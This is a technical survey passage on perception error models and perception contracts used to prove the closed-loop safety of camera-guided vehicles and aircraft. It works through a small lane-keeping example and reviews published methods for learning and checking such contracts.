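# Perception error models and perception contracts in closed-loop safety proofs

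## Why the perception module is replaced by a model of its errors

A perception error model describes mathematically the mistakes that a sensor and its learned software can make. Researchers substitute it for the real sensor and software to prove that a machine steering by camera or lidar (which measures distances with laser light) stays safe. Such machines include cars that keep to a lane, aircraft that taxi or land by video, and farm robots that follow crop rows. In each, a neural network turns an image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the lane centre, and a conventional controller acts on those numbers. The sensor and the network form the perception module.

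Engineers already test these machines in simulators and in the field, but *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests give no guarantee about situations nobody tried. A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions. Control engineers have long known how to write such proofs for machines with simple sensors, but a camera and a neural network add a component that nobody can describe in the way a proof requires.

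### The closed loop

The machine runs through the same cycle over and over, often many times a second. Its state, written x, consists of the numbers that the equations of motion need: position, heading, speed. The state and the surroundings produce sensor data, the perception module produces an estimate y, the controller computes a command u, and the command changes the state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write this closed loop with three functions. With x' for the state one step later and env for the environment, they are:

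- perception: y = h(x, env)
- control: u = g(y)
- dynamics: x' = f(x, u)

Combining them gives x' = f(x, g(h(x, env))). The dynamics f come from vehicle physics and the controller g is a hand-written program, so both can be analyzed, and only the perception module h is difficult.

The environment is everything that changes the image but is not part of the state, such as light, rain, fog, road surface and lane paint. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) holds the environment fixed for a whole run, whereas *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats it as a draw from an unknown probability distribution. The difference matters because fog that lasts for a whole drive can cause the same error at every step, which independent draws would almost never do.

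Perception usually estimates only part of the state, or something computed from it. The ground truth is the actual value of what perception estimates. For a lane-keeping car, the state includes position, heading and speed, but the ground truth may be just the offset from the lane centre.

A very small lane keeper is enough to show how the pieces fit. Let d be the car's offset from the lane centre in metres, positive to the right, and let the car be safe as long as |d| ≤ 1. At each step perception outputs an estimate y of the offset, and the controller subtracts half of that estimate:

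d' = d − 0.5y

If the estimate is exact, then y = d and d' = 0.5d, so the offset halves each step. A car that starts 0.8 m off centre is 0.4 m off after one step, 0.2 m after two and 0.1 m after three.

Real lane keepers have more parts. In the one that Hsieh and colleagues analysed, the state is a two-dimensional position and a heading. The perception module uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. The module then fits curves through the marked pixels, warps them into a view from above, and outputs the offset and the difference between the car's heading and the lane's. The controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle and caps it at the steering limit. The small example keeps only the offset.

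### What a safety proof has to show

A safety property is a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. Here the condition is |d| ≤ 1. There are two standard ways to prove a safety property.

One way to prove safety is to compute the reachable set, meaning all states the system can be in at a given time, from given starting states and errors. Suppose the small car starts anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8 and perception is exact. After one step it must be between −0.4 and 0.4, and after two steps between −0.2 and 0.2. The proof continues up to some chosen time and checks that no set contains an unsafe state. For realistic dynamics the exact sets are too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in larger sets of a simpler shape. If the larger sets contain nothing unsafe, the exact ones don't either. But a larger set may touch the unsafe region even if the real system never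 would.

The other way is to find an invariant, a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. Checking one step is enough, because if the system starts in the set and every state in the set leads to another state in the set, then by induction the system stays there forever. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) calls such a set an inductive invariant. For the small car with exact perception, the interval from −1 to 1 is an inductive invariant, because |d| ≤ 1 gives |d'| ≤ 0.5.

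Both calculations were easy because exact perception eliminated h from them. With a real camera in the loop, both require knowing which estimates h can produce in each state.

### Why nobody can prove it directly

To know the perception module's possible estimates in a given state, we would have to know the possible images in that state, and no formal specification of those images exists. Hsieh and colleagues note that "stay in the lane" is an easy requirement to write down for the car, but a lane is very hard to define by the brightness of pixels.

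The environment makes the problem worse, because a single state can produce many different images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. The state is the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the same state gives different images as light and weather change. In the driving simulations of Miao and colleagues, rain and fog increase the errors, and in one scene the detector misses the vehicle ahead. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about the sensor, because engineers may not know all the relevant environmental factors or how each one alters the image.

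Proofs about the network alone do not fill this gap. For some networks, verification tools can prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels of a given image barely change the output. But a locally robust network can still place the lane half a metre from its true position, both for that image and for every slightly altered version of it. According to Mitra and colleagues, most realistic networks are also too large for formal verification, because they can have billions of parameters.

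Several groups have tried to supply the missing description of the camera. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) identifies the lack of a mathematical model connecting state and images as a central challenge, and uses the geometry of a pinhole camera pointed at a runway. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) bounds each pixel's value as objects in the scene shift or turn, then carries the bounds through the controller and the dynamics. Another option is to train a second network to generate an image for each state, and verify the loop with these images instead of real ones.

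Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, show how far that last option has come. Their test case is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle, with greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 6,536 safe, and showed that each of the other 3,464 contains at least one unsafe run. An earlier verifier had left 38% of the cells unresolved. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. On a colour version, they resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 hours and estimated that resolving all of them would take about 3,600 hours.

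This is real progress on a problem that looked stuck, and it gives the direct route some hope, but two obstacles remain. LaneNet's input has 128 times as many pixels as these images. More importantly, the result holds for the generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee ties those images to the camera's. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the image generator behind the complete greyscale result scored 0.449 against simulated frames it had not seen in training. Their own colour model scored 0.823, but those frames also came from a simulator.

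Whether the drawn images resemble the real ones closely enough is an empirical question, so the direct route also depends on data. Since part of the argument has to rest on data either way, it makes sense to choose the part where the data are easiest to check.

### Leaving only the error to bound

The estimate is a better place for it than the image. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, considered a system with known linear dynamics and an unknown map from states to images. They did not model the images. They treated camera and network together as one noisy sensor:

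y = (true quantity) + e

where e is the perception error. At this stage the equation assumes nothing, since e is simply whatever remains after subtracting the truth from the estimate. Any module fits it, including a very bad one. The substance comes in when somebody bounds e. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use the same decomposition and give the reason it helps: a safety argument then needs a bound on the error term and no model of the full perception process.

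For the small car, y = d + e, and the loop becomes

d' = d − 0.5(d + e) = 0.5d − 0.5e

The camera, weather and network can now affect the car only through the number e. When e = 0, the offset halves as before. If the car is 0.8 m right of centre and perception outputs −1.0 (1 m left of centre), the error is −1.8. The controller then moves the car 0.5 m further right, to 1.3 m, which is outside the safe set. The same error would move a car at the exact centre to 0.9 m, which is still safe. An error of +1.8 at the original position would move the car to −0.5 m, which is also safe.

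Whether an error is dangerous therefore depends on its direction and the state in which it occurs, as well as its size. Astorga and colleagues similarly observe that full lane-keeping systems can tolerate more error when the car is mid-lane and pointing along the road than when it is near the edge or pointing at an angle to the road. A single bound on |e| for all states is the simplest error model, but it ignores both direction and state.

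Even with an error model, the true error depends on the state and the environment in ways nobody can write down, so a worst-case proof has to allow every sequence of errors within the bound. A safe system can therefore fail the proof because of sequences that may never occur on a real road. Geng and colleagues warn that this pessimism compounds as the reachable sets grow from step to step. Defining the error by subtraction also works only when perception outputs numbers. When it outputs a class, the error is a wrong label, and the model has to describe which labels can replace which.

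### One claim to test and one to prove

Replacing the perception module with a model of its errors splits the safety argument into two claims. The first is that the real module's errors stay within the error model under the machine's operating conditions. The second is that the controller keeps the machine safe whenever the errors stay within the model. When the error model is a perception contract, which maps each true state to the estimates the system can safely tolerate there, researchers call the first claim conformance and the second correctness.

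Correctness involves only f, g and the error model, with no images, so it is an ordinary mathematical problem. Mitra and colleagues stress that decades of existing tools for control systems apply to it. Astorga and colleagues accept that conformance can never be formally proved, for the same reason the direct approach failed. But engineers can test it by running the module on images with known ground truth, from a simulator or a vehicle with extra instruments, and comparing the module's output with that ground truth, both of which are short lists of numbers.

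The split also means that if engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat the tests but not the proof, as long as the new errors still fit the error model.

The resulting guarantee is conditional, and the condition is only as reliable as the data behind it. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative and that the distribution of images does not change once the system is in use. Mitra and colleagues conclude that such assurances hold only within a narrow operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. They add that labelled data are plentiful in simulation but expensive in the real world, so the test is weakest in the real world, where it matters most. One response, used in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), is to build a separate error model for each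 environmental condition, so that errors typical of one condition do not distort the model for another.

### Three families of error model

Error models can be set-based, probabilistic, or a combination of the two. A set-based model, such as an early one by Hsieh and colleagues, lists the estimates that are possible or permitted in each true state, and the proof covers the worst of them. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each estimate in each true state. Păsăreanu and colleagues built one by counting a network's mistakes on test images, and the analysis yields the probability of a failure, such as the aircraft leaving the taxiway. Statistical bounds on sets combine the two approaches. Geng and colleagues use data to find a range that contains new errors with a chosen probability, then run a worst-case analysis inside that range. For the small car, |e| might never exceed 0.5 m under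 a set-based model, exceed 0.5 m in one step out of a thousand under a probabilistic one, and stay below 0.5 m for a whole drive with probability at least 95% under a statistical bound.

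## What a perception contract says and what it proves

Perception contracts apply an old engineering idea to cameras and neural networks. An article in Nautilus explains the idea with a speedometer. A driver who knows the reading is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 miles per hour below the limit. The driver doesn't need to know why the speedometer is wrong, or in which direction, as long as the bound is right.

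### Contracts between ordinary components

*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces contracts to software engineering. In the version Bertrand Meyer popularised, each piece of code has one condition that must hold before it runs and another that must hold when it finishes. Car and aircraft makers have a similar need because they buy subsystems from suppliers who use different methods and hardware. According to Benveniste and colleagues, such projects repeatedly run into trouble because the specification omits the conditions in which a part will operate. A contract requires both sides to write those conditions down.

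The standard form is the assume-guarantee contract, a pair C = (A, G). *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) defines A and G as sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible complete history of the relevant quantities. The assumption A contains the behaviours that the component's surroundings may show. The guarantee G contains those allowed as long as the surroundings keep to A. If they don't, the component may do anything.

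Suppose a supplier offers a lane sensor for the small car of the previous section, which must stay within 1 m of the lane centre. The contract's assumption A could be that the road is dry, and its guarantee G that the sensor's error never exceeds 1 m.

Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014), in *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design*, give a rule for when one part can replace another. A contract C' = (A', G') refines C when

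A' ⊇ A and G' ⊆ G

so the new part works in at least the same conditions and delivers at least as much. (The formulas take G to include every behaviour outside A, which doesn't affect which parts qualify.) A sensor whose error stays below 0.5 m on dry and wet roads refines the one above. A sensor that manages 0.1 m, but only by daylight, does not, however good the number looks.

Two contracts (A₁, G₁) and (A₂, G₂) combine as follows, with ¬ for everything outside a set:

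- G = G₁ ∩ G₂
- A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The combined system must meet both guarantees. It also needs both assumptions to hold, except in behaviours that the guarantees already rule out. If the controller assumes an error of at most 1 m and the sensor guarantees that bound, the car as a whole needs only the assumption that the road is dry.

### What changes with a camera

A learned perception module fits this scheme badly. Its assumption would have to describe images, which nobody can specify, so engineers can only test its guarantee.

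Astorga and colleagues avoid the first problem with a contract that leaves out the image and relates the ground truth directly to the estimate. The perception module never receives the ground truth, and they compare the ground truth to the "ghost variables" that programmers add to a proof, which help specify a program but are not used when it runs. The second problem remains. In the Nautilus article, Sayan Mitra, who helped develop the method, describes the guarantee that a given network meets its bounds as statistical.

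### The definition and the proof

Miao and colleagues write the contract as a function M that assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It belongs to a particular invariant R, which the system would never leave if perception were exact, and to a particular set of environments, such as dry roads by day. With h for perception, g for control and f for the dynamics, M must satisfy two conditions for every state x in R:

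- conformance: h(x, env) ∈ M(x), for every environment in the set
- correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R, for every estimate y in M(x)

The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the state x at some step is in R. By conformance, the estimate lies in M(x). By correctness, every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state in R. So a system that starts in R stays in R, which contains only safe states.

The proof does not depend on how often errors occur or how one error relates to the next. For example, it covers fog that shifts every estimate 40 cm to the left for a whole drive, as long as the fog belongs to the set of environments and M permits the shifted estimates.

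The proof needs only a first state inside R, because each state determines the estimate and each estimate determines the next state. Perception has to conform only while the car is in R, and a conforming estimate keeps the car in R at the next step. The argument is not circular, because conformance at one step is used only to show that the car is in R at the next. The same claims about whole drives would prove nothing, because a drive in which perception fails and the car leaves R is consistent with both "if the car always stays in R, perception always conforms" and its converse.

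A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy and correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but correctness holds only if the controller is safe whatever estimate it receives. If M(x) is empty, correctness holds because there is nothing to check, but no network conforms.

The theorem of Astorga and colleagues also requires f, the model of the vehicle and its surroundings, to simulate the real ones, meaning that f can match every real move with one that leads to the same ground truth. In their example, the model lets the car skid by any amount up to a limit, so it does not have to include the exact wetness of the road. If the real car skids further than the limit, it can leave R even though every estimate satisfied M.

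### The permitted errors of the small lane keeper

The small car is simple enough to work out by hand. Its offset follows d' = 0.5d − 0.5e, and R is the interval from −1 to 1. The next offset stays in R when

−1 ≤ 0.5d − 0.5e ≤ 1

and solving for e gives

d − 2 ≤ e ≤ d + 2

Since y = d + e, the permitted estimates run from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2.

| True offset d (m) | Permitted error e (m) | Permitted estimate y (m) |
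|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 to 1 | −4 to 0 |
| 0 | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 to 2.8 | −0.4 to 3.6 |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 0 to 4 |

The permitted range is always 4 m wide, but it shifts with the car's position. At the right-hand edge, perception may place the car up to 3 m too far right, which only makes it steer harder to the left, but no more than 1 m too far left. The row for 0.8 m shows why, in the previous section, an error of −1.8 took the car out of its lane and an error of +1.8 didn't.

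A single error range for all states has to fit inside every row's range. The error can't go below −1 at d = 1 or above 1 at d = −1, which leaves only |e| ≤ 1 and discards half the width.

The permitted range of error also depends on the controller. If the controller subtracted the whole estimate instead of half of it, the next offset would be d' = d − y = −e, and the permitted error would be |e| ≤ 1 in every state. Engineers who retune the controller therefore have to recalculate the range.

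Zero is a permitted estimate in every row of the table, so a broken sensor that always reported a perfectly centred car would conform to the contract, and the car would stay at its starting offset. The contract guarantees only the invariant, which still holds because nothing in this model pushes the car sideways. If wind can push the car up to 0.1 m at each step, the controller's move must leave the car within 0.9 m of the centre, and the range of permitted errors shrinks to d − 1.8 ≤ e ≤ d + 1.8. At the right-hand edge the estimate must then be at least 0.2 m, so the broken sensor no longer conforms.

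### Robustness, accuracy and measured bounds

A sensor can be locally robust and still violate its contract. A sensor that outputs −1 for every image is perfectly robust, but when the car is 1 m right of centre, the sensor's error is −2 and the car moves farther from centre, to 1.5 m.

Average accuracy can be just as misleading. A network that is exact on 999 images out of 1,000 and has an error of −1.5 m on the other has an average error of 1.5 mm. If the bad image comes when the car is 0.9 m right of centre, the next offset is 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.2 m, and the car is out of its lane. A network that is 0.9 m off on every image has an average error 600 times as large but always satisfies the contract.

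A bound measured on data is closer to a perception contract, because it also describes a set of errors. But it is derived from the network's behavior instead of from the controller and the invariant, which determine the permitted range. Suppose the largest error in 10,000 test images is 1.3 m. This bound doesn't prove that the car stays within the invariant, because an error of −1.3 m at d = 1 leads to an offset of 1.15 m. If the largest error were 0.6 m, the bound |e| ≤ 0.6 would fit inside the permitted range in every state and so satisfy correctness. The 10,000 images would then be evidence for conformance.

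M is therefore usable only if it contains every estimate the module can output and the closed loop can tolerate every estimate in M. If, in some state of R, the module can output an estimate the loop can't tolerate, no contract exists for that R.

### The weakest assumption

The largest possible M(x) consists of every estimate that leads back into R:

{ y : f(x, g(y)) ∈ R }

This is the weakest assumption about perception that still keeps the system in R. For the small car, it is the range d − 2 ≤ e ≤ d + 2. The derivation used the dynamics, the controller and the invariant but no images, so engineers can work out the assumption before choosing a network. Miao and colleagues point to a closely related idea, the weakest precondition, in a probabilistic analysis of vision-based taxiing.

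Incer Romeo derives a general formula for the quotient of two contracts, one for the whole system and one for the parts that already exist. The quotient is the most permissive contract the missing part can have if the whole system is to meet its own contract. In a vision-based vehicle, the existing parts are the dynamics and the controller, and the missing part is perception.

The weakest assumption is harder to use for real vehicles because a contract about offset and heading has to be safe at every speed and on every road surface the model allows. Suppose the small car's steering has twice the effect at high speed, where d' = d − y. The permitted errors are d − 2 to d + 2 at low speed and −1 to 1 at high speed. A contract that mentions only the offset can permit only the errors that are safe at both speeds, which are |e| ≤ 1.

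Astorga and colleagues warn that, with realistic steering, the largest set may be too complicated for any reasonable logical formula to express. Their algorithms instead use labelled images to help choose a smaller set with a simpler description.

A contract that covers every speed is useful in testing. A car may stay in its lane during a test drive only because it is going slowly, but an estimate that satisfies the contract would also have been safe at the other speeds and on the wetter roads in the model.

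### When a premise fails

A contract can be correct even though no real network conforms to it. One cause is an invariant that is too strict. Astorga and colleagues describe a lane keeper that must move closer to the centre line at every step. This is easy with exact perception but practically impossible with a camera, because a car that is almost on the line may appear to be just across it.

For the small car, even the milder requirement that it never move further from the centre, |d'| ≤ |d|, permits only errors between −d and 3d when d is positive. At 1 cm from the centre, the error must lie between −1 cm and 3 cm. If the requirement applies only beyond 20 cm, the tightest limit on the error grows to 20 cm. Astorga and colleagues relaxed their invariant in the same way, and their algorithms could then find a contract.

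Hsieh and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. In parts of the state space, the safe sets they computed matched the real perception module poorly, which they attributed to a strong invariant. With finer sets, a narrower range of environments and different invariants, the match could exceed 90%. The match rate helps identify where the network is weak, but even a high rate isn't conformance, because the induction requires every estimate to lie in M.

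A network can also conform to a contract that is too loose to prove safety. Suppose its errors reach 1.5 m when the car is within 0.5 m of the lane centre, but never exceed 0.5 m when the car is farther out. The network satisfies the bound |e| ≤ 1.5, but this contract fails correctness because it allows an error of −1.5 at the right-hand edge. The car is still safe, and a tighter contract can prove it. If the contract allows errors of up to 1.5 m within 0.5 m of the centre and up to 0.5 m elsewhere, the network still conforms and the contract passes, with no change to the car.

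Recent work by Miao and colleagues suggests that conformance is harder to repair. They learned from data which true states could have produced each estimate, and used this to correct a simulated cruise control as it drove. Of 45 scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction made 33 safe. They suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned sets of states did not fully cover the module's real errors.

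### Contracts for a whole driving system

In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta wrote contracts for an entire driving system and checked in simulation which contracts held. They split the requirement that the vehicle never crash into contracts for the environment, perception and control. They tested InterFuser, an off-the-shelf driving network, in the CARLA simulator on a highway with two other cars.

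The perception contract allows an error of up to 2 m in another car's position along the road, but the estimate must put that car in its true lane and must not place a car that is ahead of the vehicle behind it. To allow for the position error, the control contract subtracts 2 m from the estimated gap before comparing it with the braking distance.

Goyal and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches a model for violations of a requirement, to test whether the separate contracts together imply the overall one. If they don't, the contracts are too weak. The researchers also checked whether ordinary driving violates the contracts, which may mean they are too strong, and went back and forth between the two checks. At one stage the model checker found that the vehicle could go from a state that required no braking to an unsafe one in a single step. The researchers ruled this out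 by adding an assumption that the environment never produces such a jump.

Goyal and colleagues then ran 288 simulated drives, and the extra assumption failed in 146 of them when other cars cut in at unsafe distances. The proof was still valid, but it didn't apply to those drives. They kept the assumption because they didn't want to hold the vehicle responsible for other drivers' dangerous manoeuvres. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it means the proof doesn't cover unsafe cut-ins, which are common on real highways.

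Perception broke its contract in 169 drives and control in 127, while 62 drives ended in a crash. At least 107 drives therefore had a perception breach but no crash. This is expected because a breach removes the proof of safety but does not make a crash certain. The breaches leading up to a crash are clearer evidence of which parts were at fault. In the last continuous stretch of danger before impact, perception broke its contract in 58 of the 62 crashes and control in 52.

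In three crashes, all the contracts of the vehicle under test held. In each, another car ran into the vehicle while changing lanes and dragged it forward from the side, and the simulator's crash sensor registered a frontal collision. Goyal and colleagues treat these cases as a mistake in their framework, because the recorded crashes did not meet the proof's definition of a crash.

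## Learning perception contracts from labelled data

Goyal and colleagues wrote their 2 m tolerance by hand, which is practical when one number covers every situation. Astorga and colleagues doubt that anyone could do the same for LaneNet, the lane-finding network, so they use an algorithm. A person would have to predict the network's errors in every part of the lane, then find a formula that covers them all without breaking the invariant.

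The algorithm learns from labelled data, which pairs each ground truth with the estimate perception produced from an image taken at that ground truth. A learned contract should contain every estimate in the data and still be small enough to satisfy correctness.

These two demands can conflict. At the right-hand edge, the small lane keeper tolerates no error below −1 m, so if an image taken there produces an error of −1.1 m, no correct contract can contain that estimate. Engineers can leave the image out, rule out the weather in which the camera took it, or accept a weaker invariant. The methods below make different choices, and some can't allow all the error that the loop can tolerate.

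### A disc in every cell

In 2022 Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built contracts for a small electric car that follows a lane with LaneNet. The car drives at 2.8 m/s in a simulator, on a straight lane 4 m wide. They cut the range of true positions (up to 1.2 m from the centre) and headings (up to 15° from the lane's direction) into 40, 80 or 160 cells. The contract for one cell takes three steps:

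1. Linear regression on the labelled pairs finds the typical estimate for each ground truth t in the cell, in the form At + b.
2. An optimisation program, Gurobi, searches all states in the cell for the closest unsafe estimate to that typical one. An estimate is unsafe if the resulting steering command takes the car out of the invariant.
3. The radius r is set just below that distance.

The permitted estimates then form a disc:

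M(x) = { y : ‖y − (At + b)‖ ≤ r }

The disc's centre is fitted to the data, and its radius is chosen to satisfy the proof. The disc is therefore always small enough for the proof to hold, but some of the network's outputs may fall outside it.

In the small-car example, the radius depends heavily on the regression. In the cell from 0.9 m to 1 m right of centre, the loop permits estimates from 2d − 2 to 2d + 2. If the network typically places the car half a metre too far right, the nearest unsafe estimate is 1.5 m away. If it typically places the car half a metre too far left, the nearest one is only 0.5 m away, which limits the radius to that distance. The safe range extends at least 3.4 m in the other direction, but the disc can't extend further that way because its radius is the same in every direction.

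Hsieh and colleagues then translated the discs into conditions on a C function and successfully checked them, together with the code for the controller and the vehicle, using the program analysis tool CBMC. This check is useful because the software can differ from the mathematics. For example, the steering formula divides by the speed, but the C code uses a different arctangent function to avoid a division by zero. Computing all 160 discs took 1,097 seconds, or about 7 seconds per cell.

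How often does the real network stay inside? Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision and measured it on at least 300 test images per cell. If p̂ is the measured share and p the true one, then with probability at least 1 − δ

p ≥ p̂ − √(−ln δ / 2n)

For n = 300 and δ = 0.1, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. This bound applies to each cell separately, so a few of the 160 bounds could be wrong. In the finest grid, several cells had a precision above 90%, but precision was close to zero around the lane centre.

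The low values at the centre come from the strict invariant, which requires that a tracking error V, calculated from offset and heading, never increase. In some cells even the typical estimate was unsafe, and the contract there was empty.

The best evidence that the proof is at fault, and not the network, comes from the 2021 version of the work, in which Hsieh and colleagues kept LaneNet and changed only the formula for V. When V combined heading and offset as the controller does, the gap was a diagonal band across the map of states. When V was the offset alone, the gap moved to the lane centre at every heading, and when V was the length of the vector of heading and offset, it shrank to a spot. In 2022 they replaced the requirement with a fixed limit, V ≤ 1.27, and the gap at the centre disappeared. Gaps remained in two corners of the map, where the car is far from the centre and pointing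 out of the lane, and its estimates really are dangerous.

Smaller cells raised the precision because a straight-line fit is more accurate over a short range, and one bad state can no longer reduce the radius for a large area. Testing only on two-lane roads also helped, because the estimates varied less. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities that perception estimates. With ten intervals per quantity, two quantities need 100 cells and five need 100,000. Hsieh and colleagues also tried dividing the states by the size of V, which avoids this growth, and found the same pattern of gaps. They found it again in a second case study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco.

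### Formulas learned from counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues replaced the disc with a logical formula, which can describe many more shapes. Two programs build the formula together. One, the learner, starts with the labelled pairs that preserve the invariant as positive examples and builds a decision tree that separates them from any negative examples. Each split in the tree tests a simple condition, such as whether the sum of two variables is below some number. The tree must classify every example correctly, whereas ordinary decision trees may misclassify a few. The branches that end in "permitted" make up the proposed contract.

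The teacher, again Gurobi, then looks for a pair that satisfies the formula but takes the system out of the invariant. If it finds one, the pair becomes a negative example and the learner builds a new tree. If there is none, the contract is correct and contains all the positive examples. Computer scientists call this loop counterexample-guided synthesis.

For the small car, the learner starts with no negative examples, so its first tree permits every estimate. The teacher might return a counterexample with the car at d = 1 and an estimate of −3, which sends the car to 2.5 m. The learner could then propose y ≥ −2. The teacher would return another counterexample, because an estimate of −1.5 still sends the same car to 1.75 m. After enough rounds, the learner may arrive at −1 ≤ y − d ≤ 1, which has no counterexample.

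The lane-keeping data were 24,144 pairs from simulated roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. Astorga and colleagues divided the states into 40 regions and called a region safe if every training image in it preserved the invariant. Twenty-two regions were safe under a strict invariant, which never lets V increase, and 30 were safe under a relaxed one, which lets V change freely while it is below 1. In an unsafe region, the learner produces a contract that covers only the safe images. The network has already violated that contract in the training data, so the contract can't support a proof about this network, although it can be used to tell good estimates from bad ones.

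With the relaxed invariant and any speed from 2.5 to 3 m/s, the algorithm found contracts for all 40 regions. Safe regions took an average of 15 rounds and 321 seconds, and unsafe ones 30 rounds and 872 seconds. The formulas are short, since the trees had an average of 1.8 paths and at most six in safe regions, and at most eight in unsafe regions. For the crop-row robot, with 7,733 pairs, the algorithm succeeded in all 14 safe and 11 unsafe regions, and the tree for every safe region had one path.

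One of the lane-keeping contracts covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 m left of centre and pointing slightly towards it. Write a for the offset error in metres and b for the heading error in radians, both positive when perception places or points the car too far right. The contract has three cases:

- if a + b is below 0.163, b must be below 0.132 (about 7.6°)
- if a + b is between 0.163 and 0.415, a further condition on the position and the estimated heading must hold
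- if a + b is 0.415 or more, the contract rejects the estimate

Neither error has a lower limit. A negative error makes the car steer harder towards the centre, and the steering limit caps how hard. A disc can't represent this one-sided tolerance.

Astorga and colleagues tested the contracts on 800 new simulated drives of 20 seconds each. They define "precision" as the share of pairs a contract classifies correctly, which differs from Hsieh and colleagues' use of the term. With the relaxed invariant, and formulas that could include both the true value and the estimate, precision was 99.89% in safe regions and 88.57% in unsafe ones. On 400 new runs of the crop robot, it was 100% in safe regions and 99.49% in unsafe ones.

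A verified contract never accepts an unsafe estimate, so it can only err by rejecting safe ones. These errors make the system look worse than it is, but each one still breaks conformance. An error rate of 0.11% means that at least one in about 900 of the network's estimates fell outside the contract. At 20 estimates a second, that is roughly one every 45 seconds of driving in the safe regions.

Some of the contracts also lack a complete proof. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and sometimes returned false counterexamples, which were pairs that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues accepted a contract when Gurobi could find only false counterexamples, and they acknowledge that this does not strictly prove the contract safe.

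### What the choice of shape costs

Astorga and colleagues also compared their formulas with the discs on the same car, at a constant 2.8 m/s. They trained on one road scenario and tested on another with three types of road. One set of formulas used only the errors, and the other used the true and estimated values as separate variables.

| | Formulas on errors | Formulas on truth and estimate | Discs |
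|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with a contract | 38 of 40 | 33 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Average time per region | 93.7 s | 97.6 s | 5.3 s |
| Safe training estimates included, safe regions | 100% | 99.98% | 94.68% |
| Safe training estimates included, unsafe regions | 100% | 100% | 50.94% |
| New estimates classified correctly, safe regions | 99.90% | 99.89% | 96.44% |
| New estimates classified correctly, unsafe regions | 96.40% | 96.61% | 56.83% |

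The discs are much faster to compute and can be computed for every region, but in the worst region the disc contained none of the safe estimates. The comparison slightly favours the formulas, because their averages can only cover regions where the learner succeeded. Hsieh and colleagues also did not aim to include every safe image.

More expressive formulas are not always better. At constant speed, formulas that used the truth and the estimate separately failed in seven regions, while those that used only errors failed in two. When the speed could vary, the more expressive formulas did better, with 40 successes to the error-only formulas' 36. This is probably because tolerance then depends more on the car's position, which a formula about errors alone can't represent.

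The extra freedom can also lead to overfitting. Under the strict invariant, in regions with some unsafe images, both kinds of formula fitted their own training examples perfectly. On pairs from new drives, however, the formulas on truth and estimate classified only 53.58% correctly, compared with 90.72% for the formulas on errors.

### Removing the conditions that break the proof

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lets the algorithm reduce the range of environments, which Hsieh and Astorga kept fixed. Its contract is also a ball around a typical estimate, but it uses quantile regression to set the radius from the data. Quantile regression fits a curve that a chosen share of the data lies below, so the ball is just large enough to contain, say, 91% of the observed estimates. The contract therefore fits the network to a chosen degree from the start, but it may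 be too large for the proof to succeed.

The algorithm, called DaRePC, computes every state the aircraft can reach if each estimate may be anything in the contract. It then compares this reachable set with the required flight corridor:

- If the set stays inside the corridor, the algorithm returns the contract and the environments it covers.
- If part of the set leaves, the algorithm splits the starting states in two, drops environments where the estimates are far from the truth, learns a new contract and tries again.
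- If at some moment the whole set is outside, the algorithm stops and returns those starting states and environments as a counterexample.

The environments always shrink towards a nominal one, in which engineers already know that at least one run is safe.

The first test simulated an aircraft with a six-dimensional state approaching a runway from 2.3 km away and 120 m up. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and direction. Two numbers describe the environment: ambient light brightness, from 0.2 to 1.2, and the sun's angle relative to the runway, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians.

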